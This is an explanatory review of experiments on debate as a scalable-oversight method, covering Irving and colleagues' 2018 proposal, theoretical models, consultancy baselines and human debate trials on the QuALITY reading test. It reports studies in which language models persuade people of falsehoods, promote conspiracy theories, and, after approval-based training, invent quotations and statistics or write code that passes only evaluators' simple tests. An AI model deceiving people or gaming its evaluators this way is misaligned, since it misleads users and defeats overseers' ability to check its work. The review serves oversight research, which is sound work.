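# When adversarial debate stops dishonest arguers from winning: the experimental evidence

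## What debate is meant to do and how experiments measure it

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check on their own. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do picks the winner. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can reliably assess a stronger system.

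Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards whatever earns high ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true statements from false ones, this training teaches the model merely to sound truthful. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science project. The agent makes many choices about data and method, most with several plausible options. It may also have computed hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and written up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly.

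### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to expose the faults of the first. Both systems see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner of this zero-sum game. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge, who may not have considered passports, can now focus on one factual question instead of surveying every argument about every destination.

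The full case for an answer is a very large tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if both sides choose their best arguments. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, in which a novice cannot evaluate a professional's move but can count the score at the end. They intended debate mainly as a training method. A system would argue against copies of itself and be rewarded when the judge sided with it, and it could later give its answers without a debate.

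The plan depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and it requires several conditions, each of which can fail separately. The honest debater has to find the flaw in the opposing case, so the proposal calls for debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much abler liar could build a case that the other side cannot fault. Even equal debaters may face obfuscated arguments, which are wrong somewhere but too long or tangled for either side to find the faulty step. The honest debater must also be able to explain the flaw within the limits of the exchange. The rules make this easier than in competitive debating, because exposing one false step is enough to win, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for any opposing point they leave unanswered.

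Then the judge has to recognise the flaw. One reason Irving and colleagues give for worry is that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They also imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference, but that inference still contains terms the judge does not know. They left it to experiment to determine whether a person can reliably rule on such an inference.

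### A game with hidden pixels

In 2018 language models could not yet sustain such an argument in words, so the first experiment used pictures. The debaters saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else of the image. They could not fake a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. The judge was an image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained to guess digits from a few randomly chosen inked pixels. A search program played both debaters and tried thousands of continuations before each move, so both played fairly close to optimally.

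In one version, the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it, and the honest side won on an image only if it beat all nine possible lies. In the other version, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, no advance commitment | Honest wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
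| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, making the liar commit to one digit improved the result by 25 percentage points. Without that commitment, the liar could shift to whichever wrong digit best fit the pixels already revealed. The lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not show the blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

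These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The judge was a small program, and every piece of evidence was true by construction. Irving and colleagues also played a version with people, who argued in words about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult, but they played informally and reported no win rates. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that humans might be poor judges and that training was not guaranteed to reach optimal play.

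### The complexity result and its assumptions

In a mathematical version of the proposal, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If two optimal debaters alternate for polynomially many turns, such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. With a single adviser who supplies evidence to check, the judge can decide only problems in NP, a class that most theorists believe is much smaller.

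Their example of counting primes shows how a judge can catch a false claim by checking a single number. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. She then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a number of 100 digits, this takes about 330 halvings.

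But he can do so only if he knows the true counts. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. The method for long simulations also requires every step to be deterministic, because otherwise a dishonest debater could pick the random outcomes that suit its case.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that the judge need inspect only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. As Li and colleagues observe, though, all the earlier theory treats human judgement as an oracle, which a protocol can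 consult but not look into. The proofs therefore don't show whether an actual person or language model judges well enough.

### A model in which truth sometimes loses

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate before a judge with limited patience. In the model, the world is a list of features, and the correct answer is some function of them. Each debater states an answer, and the two then take turns revealing the true value of one feature at a time. The judge updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and stops after N arguments from each side. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

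If the correct answer depends on at most N features, truth-telling wins because either debater can reveal them all alone. With N + 1 relevant features, truth-telling is no longer guaranteed to win, and the worst-case error is as large as possible. Suppose that a plan is safe only if ten conditions hold, that the judge initially thinks each as likely as not, and that all ten do hold. An honest debater with five turns demonstrates five of them, while the opponent talks about irrelevant matters. The judge then puts the probability that the plan is safe at one half to the fifth power, or about 3%.

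That outcome is worse than it has to be, partly because the judge in the model ignores the fact that debaters select their evidence. A shrewder judge would wonder why the opponent never produced a failed condition, when one would have been enough. In the 2018 game, the honest debater could also assert that all ten conditions hold and challenge the opponent to name an exception. Kovařík and Carey leave such broad claims out of their simple model, though they consider them critical to debate's success.

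They describe other hard cases. If the question is whether an odd number of features is present, the judge learns nothing until the last feature is revealed. A dishonest debater can also raise objections that take one turn to make and several to answer, and keep doing so until the judge's patience runs out. Debate favours the truth more when the arguments are independent pros and cons. Each argument then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of an answer) by a fixed amount, and both sides do best to use their strongest points. On that scale, the judge's final error equals the difference between the evidence that the two sides left unspoken. The model also suggests a practical check, which is to have the debaters swap places. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

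### Terms used in the experiments

In debate experiments, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is correct. The debater assigned the correct answer is called honest, and the one assigned a wrong answer is called dishonest. In the original proposal, debaters instead choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters assign the answers to test whether judges still pick the correct one when a debater argues hard against it.

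"Dishonest" therefore nearly always means "assigned the wrong answer", whatever the debater believes. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recorded which answers their debater model would have given on its own. It was right on 88% of questions about a supplied text, 84% of other text questions, such as mathematics and logic, and 71% of questions with images. On the rest, the "dishonest" debater was defending the answer the model preferred. This probably affects the results, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when the assigned position agrees with their prior beliefs. Developers also train commercial models to be honest, which may bias results in the other direction by making the models argue half-heartedly for answers they believe are wrong.

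Debaters can have two kinds of advantage over the judge. With an information gap, they can see evidence, such as a story, that the judge cannot. With a capability gap, everyone sees the same material but the debaters are more able. The pixel game had an information gap, which Irving and colleagues described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Information gaps are much easier to arrange. But a debater can close one by quoting the decisive passage, and no quotation will close the gap when the judge is unable to follow a calculation.

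Experiments usually measure judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly after the debate. With two possible answers, it equals one minus the dishonest debater's win rate, so an accuracy of 80% means the dishonest debater wins one debate in five. Accuracy measures only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can keep the verdict correct and still influence the judge's other beliefs by choosing which true arguments to make.

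Judges' accuracy in debate is hard to interpret on its own, so experiments compare it with accuracy under other protocols. In direct answering, the judge answers alone. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF and assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person outside the laboratory who is deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. In open consultancy, which Roger proposed in the post *Open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for.

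### Beating consultancy and beating direct answering

Assigned consultancy has a peculiar arithmetic. Suppose that the judge believes the adviser with probability b, whatever the adviser says. When the adviser is right the judge scores b, and when the adviser is wrong the judge scores 1 − b. Each case makes up half of the questions, so

accuracy = 0.5b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5.

If an adviser is correct half the time, a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%, and so does a judge who never does. A judge scores higher only by believing correct advisers more often than incorrect ones, and accuracy exceeds 50% by half the difference between those two rates. Judges sometimes fail almost completely to tell correct advisers from incorrect ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were 51.25% accurate before consultancy and 48.75%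 after it.

The effect is more troublesome when the judge already knows a lot. A judge who scores 85% alone, but follows the adviser on 40% of questions whether or not the adviser is right, would score 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 50% = 71% under consultancy. If the same judge scores 80% after debates, debate beats consultancy by nine points but is still five points worse than no help. A gain over consultancy shows that an opponent limits the damage a misleading adviser can do, but debate has to beat direct answering to show that hearing the arguments left the judge better informed.

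Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy across all their tasks. It also beat direct answering on tasks with an information gap, except with the weakest judge, but results on the other tasks were mixed. An information gap weakens the direct-answering baseline because a judge who has not read the story can only guess. Before 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges put the probability that an answer was correct between 45% and 55%. When judges can see a whole mathematics problem, they may solve it unaided, and debate could then talk them out of a correct answer.

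Some experiments report judges' accuracy before each protocol as well as after it, so readers can separate improvement from differences in starting accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's improvement accounts for 6.9 points of the final 10.1-point gap. The rest comes from the 1.4-point drop under consultancy and the 1.8-point difference in starting accuracy.

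Researchers disagree about whether assigned consultancy is a fair baseline, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) prefers open consultancy because it does not force the adviser to defend falsehoods. A judge who always agrees with an adviser that is right 84% of the time scores 84% under open consultancy but 50% under assigned consultancy. That judge would miss all of the adviser's own mistakes, so a judge can score high under open consultancy without providing any supervision.

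## False explanations when nobody argues back

Outside debate research, psychologists and AI researchers have run tests similar to consultancy, measuring how well a single persuader can convince people of something false when nobody objects. If people believe lies that go unanswered, they may need someone to answer them, so the results could support debate. How strongly they do depends on whether they show that false explanations change people's minds at all, that they do so more than false statements given without reasons, or that they do so more than honest explanations.

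### Explanations and bare labels

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, ran an early experiment with 1,192 Americans. About half of them rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then labelled the statement true or false, and the person could revise the rating. One group saw only the label, while the other also saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning it called a true statement false or a false one true.

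The explanations came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The researchers showed it 12 examples from a fact-checking dataset and had it complete "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" for each headline. An automatic filter favoured explanations that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words. The researchers checked the best ones for accuracy and logic, and kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a national bus tour for an "Abortion Without Apology" campaign, with a stop in Raleigh.

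The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers only the 589 people who rated headlines. In a regression on their five-point ratings, false labels alone raised belief in false headlines (a coefficient of 0.71) and lowered belief in true ones (−1.72). Deceptive explanations strengthened both effects, adding 0.32 to the first and −0.72 to the second. The trivia half of the experiment looks less reliable. One example in the 2024 version codes "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

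Danry and colleagues also classed each explanation as logically valid or invalid. In a valid explanation, the reasons would guarantee the label if they were true. It would be invalid, for instance, to argue that Newsmax plans to expand because it supports Donald Trump. Participants believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (−0.35), but there was no significant difference for true headlines. Some participants apparently noticed gaps in the reasoning without anyone pointing them out.

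Personal traits offered little protection. Scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind, made no significant difference. People who trusted AI more were more susceptible to false labels, but trust did not significantly change the extra effect of an explanation. Participants who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation (0.18), which may reflect overconfidence.

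The result for cognitive reflection may not hold for newer models. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified eight deceptive strategies in arguments by models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, and tested them on 602 people. Those with low reflection scores were more susceptible to two of the strategies. People who knew little about a topic shifted their opinions especially far when an argument manipulated information or exploited uncertainty. Because all the arguments were deceptive, the experiment can show that false arguments persuade, but not whether honest ones would have persuaded more.

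Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used GPT-4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-3, to compare falsehoods given with and without an explanation. University students first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. For the last round of one experiment, the researchers chose a question for each student that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and had the AI argue for the wrong answer. A conversation of up to five minutes persuaded 42% of the students. A one-line message that only named the wrong answer as correct persuaded 17%.

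Part of that gap may come from the back-and-forth rather than the reasons. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with an AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Still, the two experiments found effects in the same direction. Danry and colleagues isolated the effect of a written explanation, and Jones and colleagues found a large effect with a modern model even when people began almost certain of the truth.

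### Lies and honest arguments

Danry and colleagues' evidence that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones is weaker than their titles suggest. Deceptive explanations moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but this comparison was not in the analysis plan they registered before the experiment. They also measured the absolute change in rating, which ignores direction and depends on where people start. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by at most one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. If people's initial ratings are right more often than not, deceptive explanations have more room to change them. The MIT Media Lab project page *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* lists another paper whose title calls deceptive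 systems "just as convincing as honest" ones.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a quiz of ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts. A baseline group answered alone, but most participants chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

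| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with truthful persuader | Accuracy with deceptive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Whether Claude's lies or its honest arguments had the larger effect depends on the measure. The lies lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, and the honest arguments raised it by 12.2. But only 29.8% of the answers were wrong initially, so the honest arguments reduced the number of wrong answers by 41%, while the lies reduced the number of correct answers by 22%. On the log-odds scale, which Kovařík and Carey used in their model of debate, the effects were nearly equal, at 0.69 for honest arguments and 0.65 for lies. DeepSeek's lies had a larger effect than its honest arguments in both percentage points and log-odds (0.80 against 0.51).

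A fairer comparison uses questions on which people are undecided, so that both sides have similar room to move them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact check. In the first of four experiments, average belief started at 55 on a 100-point scale. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised it by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

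Newer models were often more persuasive, but neither arguing for a theory nor arguing against it was consistently more effective. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points in that condition. Honest persuasion produced large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points after the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% after it argued in favour.

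Jones and colleagues' results suggest that truth has an advantage mainly when people already know something about the question. Their early rounds used questions that students had answered with high confidence, sometimes wrongly. When GPT-4.5 disagreed with a student in the first round, it succeeded 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood. In the last round of the first experiment, which used questions the students were unsure about, it succeeded 76% of the time with truths and 82% with falsehoods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Truth showed no advantage in one-line messages. We would expect these results if people catch a lie by checking its reasons against what they know, but in scalable oversight the judge often lacks that knowledge.

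The newer experiments do not support the general claim that lies persuade better than honest arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues examined the related question of whether the methods that make a model more persuasive also make it less accurate. Their 76,977 British participants each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Political opinions do not have correct answers, as the questions in debate experiments do, so accuracy here refers to the factual claims the models made to support their arguments.

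Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. For one version of GPT-4o, it also reduced the share of accurate claims to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The errors themselves did not seem to help, since a Llama model told to make up information became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Most likely, people respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and models become less accurate when they produce a lot of it.

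### Training on human approval

In most of these experiments, researchers told a model which side to argue for. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval would make a model misleading without such an instruction. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems.

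Asking people to rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For reading questions, they trained one reward model on human judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. The researchers then recruited 45 people to evaluate outputs from before and after training. Each person had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run.

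| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

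The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance on a two-way choice. They were trying just as hard after the models were trained. They still used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs.

Before training, the reading model often began by defending one answer and drifted into supporting the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, it argued consistently and chose or invented quotations that fitted its answer. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. After training, the programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests evaluators tried. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's clearer attempt passed 58.3%, but evaluators could easily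 find its error.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models got better at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were very small by current standards, and evaluators had little time. Passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in the three minutes allowed.

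This study is a case of unanswered persuasion because the evaluator received only one answer, along with an argument for it in the reading task, and nobody had a reason to look for the flaw. The set-up is closer to open consultancy than to assigned consultancy because the model chose its own answer. The study shows that people accept false explanations and that training on approval can make those explanations more convincing. It can't show whether a false explanation persuaded evaluators more than no explanation, because no group worked without the model's arguments.

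### What an opponent could change

An unopposed liar can choose which evidence the audience sees, and much of that evidence may be true. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments while promoting conspiracy theories, its effect on belief fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The model could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them innocent. Checking claims one by one will not catch this, but an opponent can supply the missing context.

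When a liar has no opponent, there is also nobody to point out its errors. When students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment learned the right answer after each round, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. In a second experiment without feedback, the rates were 89% for the AI that had been wrong and 90% for the one that had been right. People who know enough can sometimes notice the errors themselves. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, some participants stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer despite Claude's arguments against it. They later followed Claude's suggestions 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. An opponent could give less knowledgeable judges similar warnings, though the judges would have to decide whether to believe them.

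When nobody argues back, the audience also hears only the liar's explanation. Yeo and colleagues had ten people think aloud while reading deceptive arguments. The readers often accepted a coherent overall account even when they distrusted particular details. Someone who doubts a statistic but hears no other explanation may reject only the statistic and still believe the rest. In a debate, the honest debater can offer a different explanation of the same facts.

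These are reasons to expect an opponent to help, but the experiments did not include one. The closest thing was a correction that Costello and colleagues gave people after the chatbot had steered them towards a conspiracy theory. A second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, and in the first experiment belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The false beliefs were therefore reversible. However, the researchers told participants that the first chatbot had misled them, and that chatbot could not reply. In a debate, nobody vouches for the honest side, and the dishonest side can answer back and attack true claims.

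Judging by Liu and colleagues' figures, an opponent might achieve little. If honest and dishonest arguments act independently, so that their effects on the log-odds add up, quiz takers who heard Claude argue both sides would be about 71% accurate, almost the same as the 70.2% they scored alone. With DeepSeek on both sides, accuracy would fall from 75.3% to about 70%. With a single persuader who is truthful half the time, it would be about 69% for Claude and 71% for DeepSeek. Debate would therefore barely differ from consultancy and would leave people no better informed than hearing no arguments.

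Debate can beat that estimate if an honest reply makes the lie itself less convincing, for example by exposing an invented quotation, rather than only adding support for the other side. It will do worse than the estimate if the liar's replies make the truth less convincing. Experiments with a single persuader cannot measure either effect.

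## Human debaters on a reading test: short and long exchanges

To find out what an opponent changes, a group at New York University had people argue both sides of questions with known answers. The group ran three experiments in 2022 and 2023, all with the same reading test. In the first two, judges did no better with the debaters' arguments than without them. In the third, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The third experiment changed almost everything about the format, so the difference between its result and the earlier ones is hard to interpret.

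### The QuALITY test

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words, and most are science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. Hired writers read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. They earned bonuses for questions that a careful reader could answer but a hurried one could not.

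Other people then answered each question after reading the text without a time limit. The researchers kept a question only if most of these readers agreed on the answer and found the question unambiguous. Five more people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to choose an answer. If most of them chose the wrong answer, the question went into the "hard" subset, which makes up half of the collection. In a final check with new readers and no time limit, the majority answer was right on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

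The test suits debate experiments because the judge cannot know the plot of an obscure story in advance, and each new story gives the debaters a new advantage. Julian Michael explained in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers could not tell whether debate had worked on questions that nobody can check. So they look for a case where some people are experts and others are not, and see whether debate brings the non-experts up to the experts' level. On this test, anyone who has read the story counts as an expert. The debates use only two of the four answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

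### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers. Each writer read the story and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, adding one to three short snippets from the text as evidence. Nobody told the writers which answer was correct, but they could presumably tell in most cases from reading the story. They earned 10 cents when a judge accepted their argument for a correct answer and 50 cents when a judge accepted their argument for an incorrect one, because wrong answers are harder to argue for.

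The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question and could see the whole story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had both sides' snippets, and in the last they had the arguments as well. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the text.

About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted hurried readers and that careful readers considered the best decoy. On these, judges were 68.0% accurate with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. On the remaining questions, accuracy was also highest with snippets but no arguments, and lowest with the story alone.

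The judges probably read little of the arguments. Their median time was 54 seconds with snippets alone and 57 seconds with snippets and two arguments, which together could be up to 1,000 characters long. Of 91 judges who answered a later survey, 51 reported using the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them after being misled. The rest gave unclear answers. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who did not. The arguments did have some influence, because judges slightly favoured the answer with the longer argument. But arguments for right and wrong answers were about the same length, so this preference could not help judges choose correctly.

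Parrish and colleagues doubted that the time limit was to blame, because giving judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds had made almost no difference in a pilot. They suspected instead that the arguments were too independent of each other. Neither writer had seen the other's case, so neither could point out its flaws.

### Adding a reply

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested that explanation. New writers read the stories and the original arguments, and each wrote a counter-argument to one side. In one story, an alien ship has captured some humans, and the question is about the ship's main concern. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer adds that bounty hunters are waiting for them. The writer who countered the wrong answer objected that the story never mentions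 bounty hunters.

The researchers also chose better judges and gave them more time. They tried out 32 freelancers, kept the more accurate half, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the replies, and could consult the story both times. A comparison group saw only the story and the snippets.

Judges could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made answering worthwhile only when a judge was at least 60% sure. Judges turned out to be overconfident, so the researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

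| What judges saw | 60% threshold: correct, wrong, abstained | 75% threshold: correct, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets, first judgement | 74.8%, 17.1%, 8.0% | 63.3%, 13.7%, 23.0% |
| Snippets and arguments, first judgement | 72.8%, 20.4%, 6.8% | 60.6%, 13.3%, 26.1% |
| Snippets, second judgement | 74.8%, 17.5%, 7.7% | 66.7%, 13.7%, 19.6% |
| Snippets, arguments and replies, second judgement | 72.2%, 20.7%, 7.1% | 64.7%, 13.3%, 22.0% |

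With the lower threshold, judges who did not abstain were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. With the higher threshold, the two groups' accuracy was almost identical. None of these differences was statistically significant. Adding replies changed the share of correct answers from 72.8% to 72.2% at the lower threshold, so a second round did not make debate helpful to judges in this format.

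Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Members of the research team read four of the stories and rated the arguments for each side. Every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, and replies defending correct answers averaged highest, at 7.9. About nine in ten replies directly addressed the argument they were meant to answer.

The raters noticed two classes of questions. In some, one answer was plainly false, and the writer defending it had to lie or take facts out of context. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible to some degree. Parrish and colleagues suspect that interpretive questions make reading comprehension especially hard to debate. On such questions the dishonest debater may not need to say anything false, so the honest debater may have no false claim to expose.

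### A hidden story and a judge who asks questions

Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge. They used only hard questions about science fiction stories. Careful readers had agreed unanimously on each answer and said that each question required more than a sentence or two of context. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six belonged to the research team.

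The judge first gave a probability for each answer. The two debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns speaking. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software verified and highlighted the quotations, so the judge could trust their wording, but not the debater's interpretation of them. After each round, the judge revised the probabilities and decided whether to continue. The judge could also question the debaters or ask for particular passages.

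Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Before the deduction for extra rounds, giving the correct answer 90% scores −0.15, and giving it 10% scores −3.3. Judges maximise their expected score by reporting their probabilities honestly. A judge who is 90% sure should continue if another round is likely to raise that confidence by about two percentage points.

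Consultancy worked the same way, except that the single consultant had as much space as both debaters combined. The researchers also ran both protocols with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in place of the human debaters and consultants, but the judges were always human.

| Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Characters of new quotation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
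| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Michael and colleagues estimated an accuracy ceiling of about 92.5%, based on the debaters' opinions of the official answers, some of which they found arguable or wrong. Human debate took judges about four fifths of the way from guessing to that ceiling. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the average story, compared with 5.8% for consultants.

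Judges of human debates were also better at recognizing when they might be wrong, although they were still overconfident when nearly certain. When they reported confidence of 95% or more, they were right 88% of the time. In human consultancies, the average score was −1.24, so judges would have scored better by stopping at 50% before the consultant said anything.

Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is barely statistically significant. With samples of this size, the margin of error is also about ten points. The reported p-value was 0.04, rising to 0.0487 after adjusting for differences between judges, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers also did not assign sessions to the two protocols at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the participants changed in between. When regular feedback sessions began, participants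 had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to handle consultancies, so part of the gap may come from practice.

### How consultants hid evidence

Dishonest human consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters won only 16% of their debates. Debate's advantage came entirely from the cases where a consultant would have been dishonest. If half of the consultants were honest, the judges' 74% overall accuracy with consultants implies that they believed honest consultants about 88% of the time, compared with 84% for honest debaters.

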